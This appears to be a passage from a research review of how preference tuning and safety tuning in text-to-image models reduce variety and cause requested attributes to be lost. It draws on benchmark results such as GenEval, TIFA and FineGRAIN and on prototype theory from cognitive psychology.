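Reward models also favour common associations between people and jobs. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models tended to score men's faces higher for jobs done mostly by men, and women's faces higher for jobs done mostly by women. In many cases, they scored men higher even for jobs that employ more women.

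To see how these preferences affect pictures, Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the image models' weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. They began with noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". When the starting picture showed someone who wasn't White, the person in the final picture was classified as White 89% of the time with HPS and 76% with ImageReward. The vast majority of pictures that started with a White person still showed a White person at the end.

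Part of this change could be due to lighting. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed images with vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, simple, muted ones. Brighter images may make skin look lighter and so affect the classification. Two models tuned with different scorers could also each produce repetitive images that look nothing like the other's.

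### When a model stops following requests for variety

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when training pushes FLUX.1-dev toward high HPS scores. It calls the loss of variety "Preference Mode Collapse" and introduces a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. The benchmark's 3,200 prompts specify different kinds of faces, art styles, layouts, and lighting or colour, with 800 prompts for each category.

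The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can produce variety on request, not how much the tables it draws vary when the prompt says only "a table". DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO are existing tuning methods, and D²-Align is the researchers' own method.

| Variety in | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
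| Art styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Lighting and colour | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reduced the score for art styles by three quarters. Models tuned with Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and gave pictures the same look when the prompts asked for "low key" or "black and white" images. The tuned models had replaced requested details with the same style. Chen and colleagues describe the look that HPS encourages as overly smooth and glossy, so this style seems to come more from the reward model's bias than from FLUX's original defaults.

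DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO also made the model worse at other requests. Its score on GenEval, which checks details such as counts and colours, fell from 0.663 to 0.522 with DanceGRPO and 0.517 with Flow-GRPO, while its HPS score rose from 0.310 to 0.361 and 0.367. SRPO improved three of the four variety scores but lowered the HPS score to 0.296. When the researchers added CLIP's measure of prompt match to the reward, Flow-GRPO's score for art styles recovered to 0.133, still well below the original 0.179.

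D²-Align corrects the reward before tuning the image model. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the HPS score of a glossy picture. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they keep the image model fixed and learn a direction b in the reward model's text embedding e. They then calculate:

e₊ = normalised(e + b), e₋ = normalised(e − b)

corrected embedding = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

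Training sets b to the value that gives pictures from the untuned model the highest corrected scores. This probably reduces the reward the image model can gain by drifting toward the glossy look. After tuning with the corrected reward, FLUX did better than the original on all four variety scores, and its HPS score rose to 0.343. Its GenEval score still fell slightly, to 0.636. The same researchers designed both the correction and the test, so the result needs confirmation on an independent benchmark.

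### How much of the lost variety can come back?

Liu, Li and colleagues measured a similar collapse in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium. They used GRPO, which draws a group of pictures for each prompt and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average. In their examples, the tuned models kept drawing similar-looking subjects in similar compositions. The researchers' remedy, DRIFT, changes the training in three ways:

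- It draws twice as many pictures as it needs and learns from a cluster of similar ones, so that a few outliers with extreme scores don't dominate.
- It adds random noise to the text embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps, where the layout forms.
- It gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group, up to a limit.

The table shows results with PickScore as the reward. DreamSim measures how different the pictures look from one another, and the Vendi Score roughly estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. The "recovered" columns, calculated for this report, show DRIFT's gain over GRPO divided by the amount GRPO lost.

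| Model | DreamSim: original, GRPO, DRIFT | Recovered | Vendi: original, GRPO, DRIFT | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.748, 0.380, 0.570 | 52% | 79.0, 36.9, 44.9 | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.647, 0.376, 0.469 | 34% | 72.7, 36.2, 44.0 | 21% |

GRPO roughly halved both measures of variety, DreamSim and the Vendi Score, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DreamSim probably overstates how much variety DRIFT restored, because DRIFT's training bonus also used DreamSim. By the Vendi Score, DRIFT recovered only about a fifth of the lost variety. With HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT recovered 46% and 23% of the DreamSim loss on the two models, but only about 13% of the Vendi loss on each.

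The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model, recovered less than a tenth of the variety lost, as measured by DreamSim, when PickScore was the reward. DRIFT also achieved higher rewards than ordinary GRPO, so these experiments don't suggest that a model has to lose this much variety to earn high rewards. The scores don't show which details became uniform, so a set of pictures could regain variety in its backgrounds while every table remained wooden.

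### Does safety tuning inherit the problem?

In principle, tuning on a safety score could preserve the variety among harmless pictures. Suppose every safe picture scores 1 and every unsafe one scores 0. The tuning formula then multiplies the probability of every safe picture by the same amount, so wooden and glass tables keep their original proportions, however small β is. A preference score ranks harmless pictures against one another, so tuning on it can change those proportions.

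Real safety classifiers don't score all harmless pictures equally. DRaFT's classifier apparently scored a harmless picture of an empty swimsuit as safer than an equally harmless one of a swimsuit with a person in it. DRaFT also makes pictures more alike when the score measures attractiveness, and *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the pictures then match their prompts much less well. The same training method could therefore narrow harmless output if a safety classifier gives different scores to equally safe pictures.

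*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of preference tuning for safety. A language model writes an unsafe prompt and a safe version that changes as little as possible, and the image model generates a picture from each. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the image model to make the safe picture more likely and the unsafe one less likely for both prompts, without a separate reward model.

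No human rater chooses between the pictures, so raters' typicality bias can't affect this step. The image model draws the training pictures, so they contain its defaults, but training needn't strengthen those defaults. If a safe scene and its unsafe partner both have a wooden table, the comparison doesn't push the model toward wood. The risk comes from details that differ between the two sets. If the unsafe scenes are usually dark and the safe ones bright, for example, training might make harmless pictures brighter too.

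On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard cut the share of unsafe pictures from 51% to 7% on its own test prompts and from 36% to 11% on prompts written by people. For harmless captions, CLIPScore fell from 33.5 to 32.3, and FID rose from 69.8 to 71.0. AlignGuard also lost some requested details in the TIFA test by Yousaf and colleagues. These tests don't measure whether it reduces the variety of default outputs.

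Liu, Chen and colleagues also tried other pictures as the preferred response to unsafe prompts. Using a black image left 21% of test pictures unsafe and raised FID to 85.4, while using a warning sign over the unsafe picture left 16% unsafe and barely changed FID. The choice of replacement can therefore affect outputs for harmless prompts, as it does in concept erasure.

### Telling the two causes apart

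No published study seems to have separated the effects of safety tuning and preference tuning in the same image model. Doing so would require four versions of the model: the original, one with only safety tuning, one with only preference tuning, and one with both. Suppose the tables in their images were wooden 70%, 72%, 85% and 94% of the time, respectively. Safety tuning would add two percentage points on its own but nine after preference tuning, so neither figure alone would describe its effect. The order of tuning might also matter.

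Research on language models has compared training stages more directly, with mixed results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite another in which some models lost the most variety during training on examples and others during DPO. Image models may differ from one another in the same way.

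Preference tuning with GRPO roughly halved the variety of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures without any added safety training, so repetitive pictures from a released model are weak evidence that its safety measures are the cause. Safety tuning with SafeText, by contrast, kept most harmless pictures fairly close to the originals. These results don't show that preference tuning is usually the larger cause, because the GRPO experiments optimized heavily for a single score, and developers may stop earlier or combine several scores.

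The kind of change can also help show whether preference tuning or safety tuning caused it. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to raise PickScore ratings, the share of pictures flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Safety tuning should lower that share. If a model starts leaving people out of swimsuit pictures, a safety measure is therefore probably the cause, while a glossy look across all subjects suggests preference tuning.

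Even a developer with every intermediate version of a model might not be able to completely separate the effects of preference tuning from those of safety tuning. ImageReward learned from human ratings of harmlessness as well as quality and prompt match, so tuning a model to score well on it is already partly safety tuning.

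## Which requested attributes are lost first?

When a safety measure weakens a model's response to its prompts, some requests may fail before others. A model might still draw a red apple on request but stop drawing a brown one. Psychologists have long studied why some apples seem like better examples of apples than others, and how an adjective changes that judgment. Their work suggests that image models should lose details that clash with an object's prototype before details that fit it. Hardly anyone has tested this directly, but published scores for safety methods give some idea of whether it is right and whether other explanations do better.

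### What makes an example typical

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) proposed that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles. Other people had rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. 400 students each listed the attributes of six items, with a minute and a half per item.

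Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's "family resemblance" score was the sum of its attributes' weights. For example, suppose the only vehicles are a car, a truck, a bicycle and a sled, and the only attributes are wheels, an engine and runners. Wheels have a weight of 3, an engine 2 and runners 1, so the car and the truck each score 5, the bicycle 3 and the sled 1. In the real data, items with higher scores tended to be rated more typical. Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 items in a category, so typical items weren't simply the ones that met a definition.

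The part about other categories resembles guidance, which favours pictures that are easy to recognise as matching the prompt. Strong guidance might therefore push a model toward typical birds even if other birds are more common in its training data. Checking this would require people to rate how typical the pictures are.

### How "brown" changes "apple"

A prompt usually combines words, and nobody can have learned a separate prototype for every combination. *Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) proposed a way to calculate a combination's prototype from an existing one. In its example, the prototype of an apple has 30 "votes" for colour, with 25 for red, 5 for green and none for brown. The votes reflect how often people encounter a colour and how noticeable it is. Each attribute is also weighted by how well it distinguishes apples from other things, with weights of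 1 for colour, 0.5 for shape and 0.25 for texture.

An actual apple has votes too, and its typicality is the sum of this score over all the attributes:

weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the object)

A brown apple has 30 votes for brown, none of which match the prototype. Its colour therefore scores 1 × (0 − 30 − 30) = −60. Its ordinary shape and texture add 2.5 and 3.75, for a total of about −54, so it is a very poor example of an apple.

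The adjective "brown" moves all 30 colour votes to brown. It also raises the weight of colour, because a brown apple now has to be distinguished mainly from apples of other colours. The illustration doubles that weight, so the same apple's colour now scores 2 × (30 − 0 − 0) = 60, and its total is about 66.

| Object | As an apple | As a red apple | As a brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
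| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

Smith and colleagues then tested the model on students' ratings of fruits and vegetables. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.88 for phrases such as "red vegetable", but was only 0.35 for "white fruit" and 0.11 for "long fruit". The researchers attributed these low correlations to having too few white or long fruits in the test. The model fit best when the weight of the named attribute was multiplied by about 4 for fruits and 8 for vegetables, so people gave that attribute far more importance than it has in the illustration.

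In this model, "brown" does not change the apple's shape or texture. Medin and Shoben's *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (1988) found that this is too simple. People judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but they judged large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so naming the material changed the size they expected. Smith and colleagues suggested that people may just remember the wooden spoons they have seen rather than combine concepts. An image model could likewise have learned from photographs that wooden spoons are large. If a safety measure then weakened the effect of the word "wooden", both the material and the size could change, although the prompt mentioned only the material.

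### Do combined concepts keep their old defaults?

Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, object to the idea that a phrase inherits the stereotype of its noun. Participants judged "Baby ducks have webbed feet" less likely to be true than "Ducks have webbed feet", and "Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet" less likely still. Even adding "quacking", which describes nearly all ducks, lowered the ratings. The researchers conclude that people don't assume, even by default, that baby ducks have the usual features of ducks. They think people combine the meanings of "baby" and "duck" unchanged, then use general knowledge to work out what such a duck would be like.

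In *On prototypes as defaults* (2007), Jönsson and Hampton reply that this greatly exaggerates the effect. Connolly's team had shown the two versions of each sentence to different groups. When Jönsson and Hampton showed both versions to the same people and let them answer "equally likely", people chose that answer 60% to 69% of the time. When they didn't, they often said that the shorter sentence was more natural, or gave a factual reason, such as that unripe peaches are less juicy. The researchers estimate that fewer than one answer in ten showed an unexplained loss of confidence in the default.

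Later studies support a middle position. In *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, Jönsson and Hampton replicated the drop in ratings and found that its size depended on how typical the adjective was. Hampton et al. attribute the drop mainly to people's lack of confidence about unfamiliar things, and conclude that it doesn't support either side. In *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* (2021), Strößner also describes a link between the two kinds of sentence. The more likely people find a statement about ravens, for example, the more likely they find the same statement about "jungle ravens".

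This dispute matters less for image models, because a model can't express doubt about a duck's feet. It has to draw them or hide them, and the usual feet are an obvious choice. The dispute is also about details that the phrase leaves open. Neither side expects a person who hears "brown apple" to picture a red one, so the prediction about lost attributes needs a further assumption about how safety measures damage a model.

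### Why the untypical attribute should go first

One such assumption is that the damaged model moves only some of the votes. Suppose a share t of the colour votes moves to the requested colour and the rest stay where they were. Suppose also that the share of votes for a colour equals its share of the pictures. If d is the share of pictures that show the colour when the prompt doesn't mention it, then:

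share correct = d + t × (1 − d)

For apples in the illustration, d is 83% for red and 0% for brown. If t is 0.9 before safety tuning, 98% of the pictures for "a red apple" are correct, and 90% of those for "a brown apple". If tuning lowers t to 0.6, these figures fall to 93% and 60%. The share of correct pictures drops by 30 percentage points for brown apples and only 5 for red ones, as predicted.

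But the two colour words became weaker by exactly the same amount. The red apples survived because the model would have drawn most of them anyway. A study that reported only the 30 and the 5 might conclude that tuning specifically damages untypical requests, when the default had merely hidden most of the damage to the typical ones. Rearranging the formula separates the two possibilities:

t = (share correct − d) / (1 − d)

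Here t is 0.6 for both colours. If it were lower for brown than for red, tuning would have done extra damage to the unusual request. The calculation also requires pictures from the plain prompt "an apple", and it becomes unreliable when nearly all of them already show the requested colour.

The formula also uses the model's own defaults rather than people's judgments of typicality. The two probably agree for apples but may not for trees, since Lynch and colleagues found that experts considered unusually tall species the best examples. If typicality as people judge it protects a request, "a very tall tree" should survive better than its frequency in the model's pictures would suggest.

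### People mention what is unusual

Another influence, reporting bias, works against the prediction. People tend to leave out what a listener would assume, so captions mention unusual properties more often than ordinary ones. This probably explains why the captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied specified gender more often for female mechanics than for male ones.

Suppose a collection has 960 photographs of red apples and 40 of brown ones, and the captions mention the colour for 5% of the red apples and 60% of the brown ones. Red apples are 24 times as common in the photographs, but "red apple" appears in only twice as many captions as "brown apple" (48 versus 24). The model therefore trains on the phrase "brown apple" more often than the rarity of brown apples would suggest.

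Reporting bias could even make a typical attribute harder to request. This may explain why LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings by default but had trouble doing so on request. People rarely write that a perched bird has its wings closed, so the model may never have learned what the phrase means. In that case, the usual formula for t would give a very low or even negative value when the requested attribute is typical.

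### The losses on GenEval

Yousaf and colleagues tested their safety methods on four parts of GenEval, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first row of the table gives the base model's scores, and the other rows give each method's percentage change from those scores. Safe Latent Diffusion is at its medium setting, and STEREO is another concept-erasure method.

| Model | Single object | Colour | Count | Two objects |
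|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 98.1 | 73.4 | 36.9 | 34.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | −1% | −4% | +8% | −26% |
| DES | −2% | −6% | −15% | −14% |
| RECE | −2% | −5% | −16% | −21% |
| AdvUnlearn | −2% | −1% | −26% | −41% |
| STEREO | −10% | −18% | −43% | −51% |
| MACE | −18% | −50% | −49% | −75% |

In most rows, the skills the base model was worst at lost the largest share of their score. Typicality doesn't obviously predict this. A prompt for three giraffes doesn't call for less typical giraffes than a prompt for one. AdvUnlearn also lost almost none of its score for colour, even though the colour prompts include odd requests such as "a photo of a yellow carrot", which it should have lost early if typicality were decisive.

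Extending the idea of a prototype to whole scenes would make the prediction hard to disprove, because almost any omission would fit it. For example, if the usual picture of a giraffe contains one giraffe and no apple, leaving out a requested apple would count as a return to the default.

The percentages exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because a loss of 10 points is 10% of a score of 98 but 29% of a score of 35. In points, MACE lost the most on colour (37), followed by two objects (26), counts (18) and single objects (17.5). The evidence that the weakest skills suffer most is therefore stronger for AdvUnlearn, whose losses on counts and two objects were also by far the largest in points.

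Prompts with two objects also give a model two chances to fail. If AdvUnlearn's 2% loss on single objects applied separately to each object in a pair, the score for pairs would fall by about 4%, but it fell by 41%. For MACE, the same calculation gives a fall of about 33%, compared with an actual fall of 75%. So these methods make individual objects harder to draw and also make it harder to put two of them in the same picture.

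Safe Latent Diffusion's gain in counting is probably not a real improvement. All the counting scores match whole numbers of correct pictures out of 320, so the gain would be from 118 correct pictures to 128, which could easily be chance. Yousaf and colleagues also left out GenEval's two hardest tests, which check positions and the colours of two objects at once, because the base model almost always fails them. The table therefore doesn't show what happens to those skills.

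### TIFA gives a different order

The same researchers report TIFA results for eleven types of question. The next table shows seven of them, starting with the one the base model did best on, and again gives each change as a percentage of the base score.

| Type of question | Base score | DES | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.1 | −15% | −6% | −18% | −35% |
| Material | 83.7 | −11% | −7% | −11% | −18% |
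| Colour | 79.9 | −8% | −8% | −19% | −22% |
| Activity | 68.2 | −7% | −15% | −27% | −21% |
| Counting | 63.6 | −7% | −3% | −30% | −13% |
| Shape | 58.0 | −8% | −10% | −35% | −20% |
| Spatial relations | 52.9 | −2% | −9% | −21% | −10% |

AdvUnlearn again did the most damage where the base model was weak, with the largest losses on shape and counting. DES, by contrast, lost the most on food, one of the base model's best subjects, and the least on spatial relations, the base model's worst. MACE also lost the most on food, and STEREO lost the most on activities.

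Across all eleven types, the correlation between the base score and the percentage lost is −0.79 for AdvUnlearn, −0.33 for STEREO, +0.27 for MACE and +0.33 for DES. If difficulty generally determined what a model lost, all four should be strongly negative. With only eleven types, the correlations for STEREO, MACE and DES are hard to distinguish from zero.

Some types also contain few questions. The shape scores are all consistent with a total of 138 questions, in which case RECE's apparent 15% improvement on shape would be only 12 more correct answers.

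How much of an attribute is lost depends heavily on the test, so a claim such as "colours survive safety tuning" is too general to be useful. STEREO lost 43% of its counting score on GenEval but only 3% on TIFA, whose counting questions seem to be easier, since the base model scores much higher on them. AdvUnlearn lost 1% of its colour score on GenEval, 19% on TIFA and 49% on T2I-CompBench++. GenEval's colour test uses one object with one colour, whereas the colour prompts in T2I-CompBench++ generally give two objects different colours. AdvUnlearn's model can apparently still produce yellow but has trouble putting it on the right object.

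### Four possible explanations

At least four properties of a requested attribute could determine how soon a model loses it: how atypical it is for its object, how rare it is in the training data, how hard it is to combine with the rest of the prompt, and how close it is to the content that the safety measure removes. These properties overlap a great deal. A blue banana is atypical, rare and presumably hard to draw, so if a model drew a yellow one instead, researchers couldn't tell which property was responsible.

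The difficulty of combining things best explains AdvUnlearn's results. The method hardly affected results for prompts with one object or one colour but seriously harmed them when a prompt required two. This difficulty doesn't explain why DES and MACE did worst on food, since a request for soup seems simpler than one for a small blue book on a large red one.

Closeness to the removed content has the most direct support, because researchers have varied it deliberately. In tests by Wei and colleagues, erasure degraded similar objects much more than randomly chosen ones. Closeness might also explain some of the TIFA results. Activities usually involve people, and erasing nudity is meant to affect how the model depicts bodies. Food may have done so badly because some food words also refer to bodies, as in "chicken breast", but this is only a guess. Comparing each TIFA prompt's embedding with that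 of "nudity" would show whether the closest prompts lost the most.

Rarity is harder to judge, because neither GenEval nor TIFA measures how often a request appears in training captions. The oboe and the bell cote, which erasure damaged easily, may be rare in the training data, but the base model may also have drawn them badly because their shapes are complicated. Penguins could help separate rarity from typicality, because photographs of them are plentiful but people consider them poor examples of birds. If safety tuning damaged "penguin" much more than an equally common but more typical bird, typicality would be the better explanation.

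Even without a safety measure, the evidence that typicality predicts which attributes are lost is mixed. In the stereotype tests by Dai and colleagues, strong defaults did not make requests for the opposite fail more often, but they made the failures look more stereotyped. Typicality may therefore predict what replaces a lost attribute better than it predicts which attribute the model loses.

GenEval's colour prompts would allow a more direct test. They include unusual colours for an object, such as a yellow carrot, and typical ones, such as "a photo of a black tv remote". MACE halved the colour score, so there are plenty of new failures to compare, but Yousaf and colleagues report only the combined score. Researchers could have people rate how typical each colour is for its object, generate some pictures without naming a colour, and calculate t for each prompt before and after the erasure.

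### Stereotypes that survived a direct contradiction

Early image models already failed at atypical requests. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tried to correct Stable Diffusion's stereotypes by contradicting them in the prompt. The model drew people with dark skin for "a poor person". It still did so in most pictures for "a white poor person", though it added some features such as blue eyes. For "a photo of an African man and his fancy house", it drew a simple hut or a broken building, and replacing "fancy house" with "mansion" didn't help.

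The blue eyes in these pictures suggest that "white" had some effect, but not enough to change the skin colour. In terms of the apple example, some votes moved and the rest stayed on the default. Smith and colleagues allow for something similar in a footnote, where they say that a few votes might stay on red in "brown apple" because the two colours are alike.

Given another prompt, "a photo of a wealthy African man and his house", the model put the man in a suit but kept its default house for "African man", which no longer suited the scene. A person would probably expect the man's wealth to affect his house too, just as people expect a wooden spoon to be large.

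Bianchi and colleagues also tested OpenAI's DALL·E, which had filtered training data and other measures against bias. When prompted for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed visibly disabled people listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Both prompts ask for one woman with one attribute in the same role, so difficulty in combining a person with a role can't easily explain why only one of them failed. DALL·E may still have failed because its training data contained few pictures of disabled women leading meetings, or because it also had to draw a wheelchair or another visible sign of disability.

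The researchers chose striking examples and didn't count how often stereotypes persisted when prompts contradicted them, so the pictures can't establish their conclusion that the model is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness. Adding "from diverse cultures" to a prompt did produce more varied software developers and flight attendants, though it didn't help with "terrorist". The researchers also had no version of DALL·E without its safety measures, so they couldn't test whether those measures made the stereotypes harder to override.

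### Strange requests that newer models can draw

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models released in 2023 and 2024 on prompts written to make them fail. It used 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of failure, and people judged whether each picture avoided the failure being tested. This table shows the success rates for three of the models.

| What the prompt tests | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX |
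|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of particular objects | 40% | 97% | 93% |
| Textures of particular objects | 23% | 63% | 43% |
| Shapes of particular objects | 3% | 50% | 60% |
| Things left out on request | 46% | 46% | 25% |
| The opposite of a normal relation | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Exact numbers of objects | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded on nearly all the colour prompts, a group that includes the very unusual "a miniature red sheep driving a white car". They failed on every counting prompt. The example in that group asks for two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate. These are ordinary objects, so the difficulty must lie in getting both numbers right.

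The opposite-relation prompts point the other way, since they reverse how things normally relate to each other and hardly ever succeeded. The texture prompts, such as a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper, fall somewhere in between. But Hayes and colleagues didn't pair these prompts with ordinary versions, such as a wooden boat on a sea of water, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure comes from the strangeness of the request and how much from its complexity.

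The improvement on colour also makes it risky to apply results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models. SDXL succeeded on 40% of the colour prompts, and the later models on more than 90%. A new model may keep an attribute that an old one could barely produce and might have lost after a little safety tuning. Newer commercial systems such as GPT Image 2 may be better still, but GPT Image 2's near-perfect score in the test by Dai and colleagues was for prompts about social stereotypes, not prompts that specify unusual materials or exact numbers of objects.
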